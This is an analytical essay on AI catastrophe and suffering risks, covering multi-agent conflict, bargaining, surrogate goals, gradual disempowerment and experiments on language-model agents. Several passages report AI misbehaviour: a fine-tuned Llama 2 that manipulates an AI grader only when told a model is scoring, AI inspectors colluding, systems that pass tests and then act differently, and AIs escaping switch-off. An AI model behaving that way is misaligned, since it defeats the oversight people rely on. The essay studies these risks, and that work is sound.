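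*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a minor accident at OpenAI that followed the same pattern. OpenAI was training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of several samples, a second program (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write whatever the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from natural language. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward, so the language model began learning to write what people liked least.

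That error alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

Because of the fault, an instruction meant to keep explicit text out led the system to produce it. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online post, cites the accident in questioning whether the worst outcomes would require a "negative miracle". The accident is good evidence that a mundane mistake can reverse a system's goal while leaving it competent. It is much weaker evidence about s-risks, because anyone who read a sample would have spotted the fault and could have stopped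 the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop a run, much as workers can halt Toyota's production line by pulling a cord. To lead to an s-risk, the error would have to get through testing and remain in a system too powerful for anyone to switch off.

Training data can also reverse a model's preferences without a coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a modern reward model whose preferences reversed in seven subject areas after extra training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single other area. The researchers used harmful data on purpose, though, and a preference for harmful answers is still far from a plan to create suffering.

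A near miss might also be subtler than a reversed sign. An AI could want conscious minds to be happy but misunderstand what happiness is, and so fill the universe with minds that suffer.

### Does alignment work raise or lower the risk?

An AI system that escaped human control might run huge numbers of simulations that involve suffering while planning how to reach its goals, or it might start destructive conflicts with other systems. Alignment work makes both less likely, and could also give people time to think before they settle space or create digital minds.

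The two dangers already mentioned, cruel users and near misses, are on the other side. DiGiovanni adds that even well-meaning people may not care about digital minds, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread life through the galaxy without making sure the lives were good.

The balance depends on which outcomes the work makes more or less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI with an unrelated goal has a 1% chance of causing an s-risk, a near miss 5%, and an aligned AI 0.5%. If the chances of getting these kinds of AI before any extra work are 50%, 10% and 40% respectively, the total risk is 1.2%.

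| What ten percentage points of extra success do | Total s-risk |
|---|---|
| No extra work | 1.2% |
| Turn unrelated goals into aligned ones | 1.15% |
| Turn unrelated goals into near misses | 1.6% |
| Turn near misses into aligned systems | 0.75% |

Given these figures, work on systems that would otherwise have unrelated goals increases the total risk if more than one in nine of the systems it changes become near misses.

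Defenders of alignment work can reply that hardly anyone will deploy an AI with an unrelated goal. Every developer wants its system to do what it is asked, and obvious methods might roughly achieve this even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Most extra work would then turn near misses into successes, as in the last row. This is plausible for today's chatbots. But some researchers think training could produce a powerful system that appears to share its developers' goals but has an unrelated one. If they are right, partial progress is more dangerous.

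A more targeted approach is to make failures less severe. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor argues that technical work against traits such as spite will probably make the most difference in systems that are not fully aligned. An AI that does what its operators intend should help them remove any spite they don't want, and operators who want a spiteful AI are unlikely to install a fix. DiGiovanni suggests that coarse control over a system's preferences may be enough to avoid the worst outcomes, even if full alignment proves too hard. Taylor is fairly unsure whether anyone could exert such control over a misaligned system.

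Different kinds of alignment work have different effects on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale). Checking reward signals for reversals and making it easy to stop a bad training run almost certainly help. Teaching an AI to care deeply about every sentient being is riskier, because if its values came out slightly wrong, the error would affect more kinds of minds.

### How groups of AI agents fail

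Conflict between AI systems could cause suffering even if alignment were perfect. Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict happens between agents whose goals differ but do not completely clash, and covers any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. By this definition, which is broader than the everyday one, diners are in conflict if everyone's AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town and cancels most of them later. Collusion happens when agents cooperate even though people want them to compete or check one another. For example, a company might use one AI to inspect another's work for sabotage, but the inspection is worthless if the two are working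 together.

Miscoordination should become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own incentives lead to both. Their report lists seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
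|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may gain by hiding them | A buyer cannot trust the seller of a good used car, so the sale falls through |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters how the whole group behaves | An error grows as one agent passes it to the next |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful traits | Competition rewards agents that bully their rivals |
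| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another enter feedback loops | Trading programs trigger each other's sales before people can step in |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | More victims of ransomware pay because the hacker can guarantee to restore their data |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several agents each perform one harmless step in making a dangerous chemical |
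| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack | Agents with limited access combine what they know to reconstruct private information |

One failure can involve several factors. Two agents might come into conflict because each has private information, escalate the conflict by reacting to each other, and be unable to end it because neither trusts the other's promises.

### Why faithful agents can still fight

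Aligning each agent with its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not prevent conflict, as Hammond and colleagues argue and a model from political science shows. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to a settlement. He argued that there are essentially two reasons: states have private information about their strength and resolve and may gain by misrepresenting it, and they sometimes cannot make a believable promise to keep an agreement.

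To see the effect of private information, suppose agents A and B act for two companies that both claim a resource worth 100. Each agent's only goal is to get as much as possible for its own company. If they fight, the winner takes the whole resource, and each side loses 10 in costs.

A wins a fight with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. By fighting, a strong A can therefore expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and a weak A can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so neither will settle for less. A knows its own strength, but B knows only that A is weak with probability 0.6. B makes a single offer, and if A refuses it, they fight.

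| B's offer to A | If A is weak (probability 0.6) | If A is strong (probability 0.4) | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts and B keeps 60 | A fights and B expects 10 | 40 |
| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | 30 |

B's expected payoff from fighting a strong opponent is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, as shown in the top row. If B offers 40, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, which is more than the safe 30 it would get from offering 70. An offer between 40 and 70 would give more to a weak A without satisfying a strong one. B therefore offers 40, and there is a 40% chance that A is strong and they fight.

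Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal could have. If A is strong, A expects 70 from fighting and B expects 10, but dividing the resource 80 to 20 would have given each 10 more. Yet neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed. B's company, knowing only what B knew, would have told it to make the same offer.

A cannot avoid the fight by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same to get B to raise its offer from 40 to 70. If B could verify A's strength, it would offer 70 to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, and its own expected payoff would rise from 40 to 48. But to prove its strength, A may have to show how its defences work, which could make it easier to beat.

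The result depends on what B believes and on the cost of fighting. B gambles only if it puts the probability that A is weak above 0.4. Even at 0.6, B would make the safe offer if fighting cost each side more than 22.5. Better information or a higher cost of fighting could therefore prevent a fight, but making the agents more faithful would not.

One example proves that alignment doesn't guarantee peace, but we can't use it to estimate how often aligned systems would fight. Its figures are invented, and real negotiators can make more than one offer. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, also lists causes that this model leaves out, including disputes over things that the parties cannot divide.

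### Promises and threats

Agents can also fight when neither has private information. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, so each expects a payoff of 40 from a fight. A will soon get better hardware and will then win nine fights out of ten. If B waits, its expected payoff from a later fight will be 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, and A will have no reason to offer it anything.

A might promise to split the resource equally after the upgrade. Both agents would prefer 50 each to fighting now. But A will gain by breaking the promise once it is strong, and B knows this, so B attacks now.

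Hammond and colleagues mention a parallel with one account of the First World War, in which Germany worried about Russia's rising power and Russia could not credibly promise not to expand its influence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies the argument to states competing to build superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant, because the state that builds it first might become so powerful that nothing could hold it to its earlier promises.

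AI agents may be better than people at making promises that others believe. Other parties could inspect an agent's code or verify that it had erased a secret, whereas people can't forget a secret on request. But agents could use the same ability to bind themselves to carrying out threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Because people had little chance to stop it once it was triggered, the threat was more believable, but a false alarm was also more dangerous.

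Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so a victim may refuse to give in, hoping the threatener will back down. A threatener that has bound itself to follow through cannot back down. The victim can protect itself by committing just as firmly never to give in, but if both commit before learning what the other has done, the threatener will carry out a threat that neither side wanted carried out. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought through the consequences.

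Threats are the main link between conflict and deliberate suffering. An effective threat targets whatever the victim most wants to avoid. If an AI cares about the welfare of digital minds, an adversary might threaten to create millions of them in agony. The adversary only has to believe the threat will work, even if it has no desire to cause suffering. Taylor describes deliberate suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems as the Center on Long-Term Risk's primary concern.

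Taylor lists several traits that would make such conflicts more likely: a tendency to make large threats, a willingness to take risks, spite (a preference for frustrating what others want) and vengefulness (spite towards those who seem to have done wrong). In the simple bargaining model, if B counted every unit that A received as half a unit lost to itself, it would risk a fight whenever it thought the probability that A was weak was above about 0.31, instead of 0.4.

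### Making threats and fights less harmful

If people cannot prevent every threat, they may be able to make the ones that fail harmless. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owners really care about. Suppose agent E demands 30 from agent T and commits to creating a million suffering minds if T refuses. T's owners would count the creation of those minds as a loss of 100, and E would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. T gives in nine times out of ten.

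Before this happens, T's owners could train it to treat a harmless event, such as a computer printing a particular meaningless number, as if it were as bad as the suffering. T must respond to threats about the number exactly as it would to threats about suffering. If printing the number takes slightly fewer resources than creating the minds, E has a reason to threaten to print it instead.

| | Without the surrogate goal | With it |
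|---|---|---|
| T gives in | T's owners lose 30, E gains 30 | T's owners lose 30, E gains 30 |
| T refuses | T's owners lose 100, E loses 5, a million minds suffer | T's owners lose nothing, E loses slightly less than 5, nobody suffers |

The surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion, since T still gives in nine times out of ten. The goal also has to be convincing, because if E suspects that T's owners will override T because they don't care about the number, E will threaten to create the suffering minds instead. And if the new goal makes T give in more readily than before, T will attract more threats.

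Surrogate goals are one way to achieve a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider people who let agents negotiate for them and who can change the agents' instructions beforehand. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the negotiation turns out. The people do not have to predict what the agents will do or agree on which deal would be fair, but they do have to be confident that the agents will bargain under the new instructions just as they would have under the old ones.

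The earlier dispute over a resource worth 100 shows why this condition matters. The two companies could agree that if A refuses B's offer, the agents will simulate a battle with the same odds as a real one and the winner will take the resource, so nothing is destroyed. If the agents bargain as though a fight still cost each of them 10, B again offers 40, a weak A accepts and a strong A refuses. A strong A now expects 80 instead of 70, a weak A still gets 40, and B's expected payoff rises from 40 to 44.

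Suppose instead that the agents take into account that refusing an offer no longer causes real damage. A weak A will then hold out for 50 and a strong A for 80. B's best offer is 50, which gives B an expected 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, less than the 40 it expected when fights were real. The simulated battle still avoids all the damage, but B's company would now have a reason to reject it.

The theory leaves some practical problems unsolved. Both sides must trust the simulation to reproduce the real odds. The loser must also accept the result instead of starting a real fight, which brings back the commitment problem. If several safe improvements are available and each favours a different side, the companies also have to bargain over which to adopt. Researchers have begun testing surrogate goals in language models.

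### Would capable systems avoid conflict anyway?

An obvious objection is that highly capable AI systems would find these solutions themselves. If a fight would leave both sides worse off, two very intelligent agents should be able to foresee this and agree on something better, without help from researchers today. Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni discuss this objection in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), where "AGI" means an AI with general abilities at least comparable to a human's.

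The objection is serious because AI agents could have tools that people lack. Game theorists have shown that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even when each would normally gain by betraying the other. Each program cooperates only if the other is an exact copy of itself, so changing one of them to cheat would end the cooperation. Similar agents might also cooperate without reading any code, if each reasons that the other will probably make the same choice.

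But intelligence alone does not guarantee access to these tools. A highly intelligent agent may be unable to prove what it knows without exposing a weakness, or its rivals may be unable to verify the evidence. It may also be unable to make a binding promise. Hammond and colleagues note that bargaining failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve them by default. Someone has to build the means of verification and commitment, and the agents' owners have to allow their use.

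Agents could also inherit commitments they would not have chosen. Suppose one developer trains its agent to reject any deal that departs from an equal split. Another trains its agent to divide resources according to what each side contributed, which here entitles the second agent to 70 out of 100. Both rules are reasonable, but together the agents demand 120 of the 100 available. If neither can reconsider, they will fight even though they know each other's strength exactly and an equal split would leave both better off than fighting. Greater intelligence will help only if the agents gain it before they are committed, or if the developers left room for them to change their minds.

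Finally, the objection assumes that conflict leaves the agents themselves worse off. A spiteful system may prefer to lose 10 if its rival loses 20. Even a bargain that suits both agents can be terrible for others. If two AI systems agree to divide a galaxy and fill it with suffering workers, neither has a reason to reopen the deal, and the workers had no part in negotiating it.

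## Theories that link smaller harms to existential catastrophe

The choice between present and existential risks would matter less if present harms could lead to existential ones, because a researcher who fixed a carelessly designed welfare program might also be protecting the long-term future. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, call the choice a false dichotomy because both problems share root causes: developers cannot make AI systems behave exactly as they intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them properly. Other writers go further and describe how ordinary harms could lead to catastrophe.

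### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. In the decisive version, one abrupt event is enough, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Similarly, no single greenhouse gas emission does noticeable damage, but together emissions may change the climate irreversibly.

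Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected household devices are everywhere. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance leads people to censor themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

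Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them, which makes it harder to restore order. AI system faults that mattered little in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

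Kasirzadeh explains well why a damaged society might cope badly with a shock, but less well why the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains why a crisis would spread quickly, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. The final shock in her scenario, an attack that blacks out three continents, would also be a disaster for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much the earlier harms contribute.

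Kasirzadeh calls her scenario a "perfect storm". The more harms such a catastrophe requires, the larger the share of the risk that work on one harm can remove, but the smaller the risk is to begin with. In an invented example, each of five harms independently has a 30% chance of becoming severe. If civilisation collapses only when all five do, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and halving the chance of any one harm halves the risk. If any three are enough, the risk is about 16%, and halving the chance of one harm lowers it to about 12%. Kasirzadeh thinks the harms reinforce one another, which would raise the risk in both cases and also make work on one of them help against the rest. She proposes computer simulations to test this.

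### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how catastrophe could happen without a sudden collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these institutions need people to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

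In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers and cafés supply it because customers can pay. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to those that replace them. Wages will shrink, businesses will have less reason to make what people want, and strikes will lose their force. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits while most of the economy serves other purposes. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

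Culture has also depended on people. A community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideology disappeared with it. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave the same way. People did much of the spreading, so the example shows only part of the mechanism.

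Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and the possibility of revolt restrains even dictators. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated its police would be free of these limits. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil and so has less need to answer to its citizens. This precedent supports the theory but does not show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

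This can happen even if no individual AI system is misaligned. Suppose one system lawfully raises a company's profits, another collects taxes efficiently, and a third writes stories that readers enjoy. Each does what its owner wants, but the company no longer employs anyone, the government gets its revenue from the company instead of wage earners, and human writers lose their audience. Making each system more faithful to its owner would not restore the roles people had lost.

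Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state could protect people from the economy, or that voters could protect themselves from the state, because companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence both politics and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, for example, people come to rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

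Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this theory and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence disappearing may organise against it, and fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a serious objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, and it is strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people. Later, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, automated surveillance could let a state break up protests before they had any effect. Much depends on whether people organise while they still have leverage. Jedlička also expects that resistance could bring major social conflict.

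### Multipolar failure

Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, tells a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several actors hold power instead of one. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

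Critch then changes the details of the scenario, but everyone still dies in both versions. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks keep pace by automating too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down one company may likewise change little, because competition pushes another to take its place. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing the competitive pressure.

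In the bargaining model of conflict, agents do harm because they fail to reach a deal, whereas in the production web their deals succeed and harm people who are not part of them. But Critch wrote every version of the production web to end the same way, so the shared ending is not evidence that competition would force it.

The story also doesn't explain why companies would damage the air and water their own shareholders need. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as the companies in the story. One possible explanation is that each company causes only a little of the damage and would lose money by stopping alone, which is a familiar regulatory problem. Another is that the shareholders would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite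 starting from a strong position. Either explanation could be right, but both require assumptions beyond automation.

| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Damage to trust, security and the economy | Institutions' ability to do without people | Trade among automated companies |
| How it ends | A shock causes a collapse | People lose their influence, perhaps without a crisis | Companies destroy what people need to live |
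| Why people cannot reverse it | Society is too weak to recover | Work, taxes and protest no longer give them leverage | They depend on the companies, which are well defended |
| Must AI systems have the wrong goals? | No | No | Yes, in Critch's version |

### When work on present harms also reduces existential risk

Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail, though she accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. Even if she is right, a particular project on present harms may not reduce existential risk. It does so only if the harm and the catastrophe share a cause and the same work addresses both. The damage must also be hard to reverse, since only permanent losses count as existential.

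Automated welfare comes close to meeting all three conditions. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud using risk profiles created with AI, and its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty. According to Brauner and Chan, the authority had replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency, the same pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to act on whole states. A law giving every claimant the right to a human official who could overturn the decision would help victims now and keep in place people who can refuse to carry out an unjust policy. Reversing the automation of an entire state would be much harder than reversing a bad welfare decision is today. Still, one such law may do little to reduce existential risk, since it would leave the army and the tax base unchanged.

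Independent audits meet the conditions less fully. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope that audits could later catch systems that try to escape human control. Both jobs require legal access to a company's systems, so a law passed for one would help with the other, though the tests would be quite different.

The conditions do not hold for deception by a highly capable system. Brauner and Chan describe a health system's algorithm that was supposed to allocate care according to need but used past spending as a stand-in. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. In the abstract, this is the same mistake as giving a superintelligence the wrong goal. But an analyst can find the hospital's mistake by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were. A system trying to deceive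 its developers might recognise such a test and pass it, then behave differently once in use. Better medical records would not help with this, and researchers would need ways to inspect the system's internal workings or limit what it could do. The system also would not need a weakened society to be dangerous. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on current harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

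Work on existential risk sometimes conflicts with work on known harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that limits on publishing AI models might help prevent a system from escaping control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. Their own example suggests that the reverse can also happen, because if a law required companies to publish their models for transparency, nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

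Financial support for people who lose their jobs raises a similar difficulty. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the response to a gradual loss of control lies outside AI companies, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. A guaranteed income would help meet those needs, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, it would also make people more dependent on a government that no longer needed them. That dependence is a reason to protect people's political power while supporting them financially, rather than to withhold the support.

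### The checkpoints argument

Richards and colleagues are more optimistic because automating an economy would take a long time. AI systems need people to mine metals, ship goods, run power plants and make chips. A superintelligent AI would therefore have reason to keep people alive until machines could do this work, and robotics is developing more slowly than software. Governments would also have to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction, and people decide whether to build more data centres. At each of these "checkpoints", people could notice the growing danger and step in. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction but do not think it should be a global priority.

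Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine this argument alongside the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They set it out roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons, as well as their ability to switch it off.
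3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some moments of choice are important, but reject the third premise for every checkpoint after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities without waiting for permission, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

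They think the decision whether to build it is more promising. Even then, developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and all of them would have to refrain from building it. New abilities have surprised developers before. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023. That is some evidence about competition, but little evidence of what companies would do after a serious accident.

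This rebuttal depends heavily on how capable the system is. Swoboda and colleagues take superintelligence to mean a system that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, and such a system could probably get around an off switch. But it could not make chips just by trading shares or breaking into computers, so it might need human workers for years, as Richards and colleagues argue. It would not have to tell them who they were working for, though, and workers who did not know would have no reason to stop.

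Richards and colleagues' advice on priorities also depends on an assumption outside the three premises, that people can wait until the danger is visible and still finish the necessary work in time. That may be true of removing an AI system from the nuclear chain of command. It is much less likely to be true of research on detecting deception, which nobody can be sure of completing by a deadline. Brauner and Chan think even twenty years is a short time to build international institutions for governing AI.

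People may see gradual disempowerment happening and still not stop it, because each step in automating the economy brings cheaper goods and higher profits. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A slow transition gives people more chances to act, but each time they don't, they may have less power to act later.

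### The argument from human frailty

Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, biased or malicious, and that it is enough to deal with those faults. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, it has four main premises:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty contributes to it.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to do this anyway.
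4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The fourth premise fails because people may have to study those scenarios to learn which frailties matter. A hospital can train its staff to question an AI system's advice, but that training won't teach an engineer to recognise a system that is hiding its abilities.

The first premise is either false or too broad to help anyone decide what to work on. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If their lack of coordination doesn't count as frailty, the premise is false. If it does, then so does the cause of every accident with any technology.

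Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough for the second premise to offer much protection. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, disagree so widely about its dangers that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people corrected familiar failings. For example, rules against hasty releases could prevent harm from today's chatbots and from more capable systems. But a careful company could follow such rules and still miss a system that behaved well only during tests.

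## Experiments on AI systems

AI systems are too new for there to be much historical evidence about whether they would fight, collude or turn malicious. But researchers can give several language models a shared task, or retrain one model on unusual data, and count how often something goes wrong. Experiments on groups of models are mostly relevant to multi-agent risk, while those on a single model's character are more relevant to s-risk, because a powerful AI that aimed to cause suffering could do far more harm than an indifferent one.

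### An ambulance and two sets of traffic rules

Hammond and colleagues tested whether two competent AI drivers would get in each other's way. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and fine-tuned each one, or trained it further, on a small set of examples. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind both cars on a two-lane road. A third model described pictures of the scene in writing, and each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane, without consulting the other. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the two moves blocked the ambulance.

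Ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The gap is much too large to be chance, but the design nearly guaranteed it, because the researchers had taught the two cars to move in opposite directions. Testing a pair trained on the same country's rules would have shown how much of the increase in failures came from the clash of rules and how much from the extra training. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering.

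The result is more useful as a warning about testing. Either specialised model could have done well on roads where everyone followed the same rules it did, so a company that tested each model separately might not have noticed a problem.

Errors can also build up as models pass information along. In another of the group's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite a fresh copy of the model answered ten factual questions about the article. The answers gradually became less accurate.

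### Shared resources

Unlike the two cars, which had the same goal, agents that share a fishing ground have partly different goals, because each gains by catching more but all of them lose if the fish run out. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of this problem with versions about a lake, a pasture and a polluted river.

*Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study that uses the same game, gives specific numbers for the rules. The pool holds at most 100 units, and the game lasts up to twelve rounds. In each round, every agent privately names an amount to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents each take 10 units from a full pool, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so each agent can collect 120 units over twelve rounds. If they each take 20 in the first round, nothing is left and each ends up with 20.

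In the original GovSim, agents could also talk to one another between harvests, but Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going only 54% of the time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. When Piatti and colleagues added a line telling each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take, groups preserved the resource better. This suggests that the failures came more from miscalculation than from greed, and it gives some reason to hope that better models would do better without help.

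Later work is less encouraging. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents run a fishery and can make laws for it. They discuss rules, write them as short programs, and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for catching too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. The researchers tried the game with enough fish for everyone, with exactly enough, and with too few to support all five by fishing alone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted them down. More time to reason helped somewhat, as did a stock of resources set aside at the start.

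A hint about arithmetic would not fix this, because the agents had already found a remedy. But the scarcest version also poses a moral problem that GovSim did not. Saving the group may mean sacrificing one of its members, so a vote against such a law is not obviously a mistake. The researchers could also steer how willing agents were to sacrifice themselves and others, so the votes are not evidence of a fixed trait of language models.

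### Cooperation, collusion and oversight

Cooperation also varies between models. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents could give money to one another, and each gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. The most successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up richer than groups running OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three models are now old, so the ranking may no longer hold.

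People do not always want AI systems to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because a program that undercut its rival set off a temporary price war. Fish and colleagues later found that language models could do the same, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high prices went.

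If AI systems can collude on prices without communicating, they might also collude when one is supposed to check another's work. The comparison is limited because a pricing program competes with the same rivals repeatedly and can immediately detect whether they have cut their prices, whereas an AI inspector may never check the same system twice.

A system can also attack its overseer instead of colluding with it. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on 120 short texts that mentioned a trick for manipulating language models. They asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When they told it that another language model would score the reviews, it successfully used the trick about 4% of the time and received a score of 1,000. When they told it that a human would score them, it never tried the trick.

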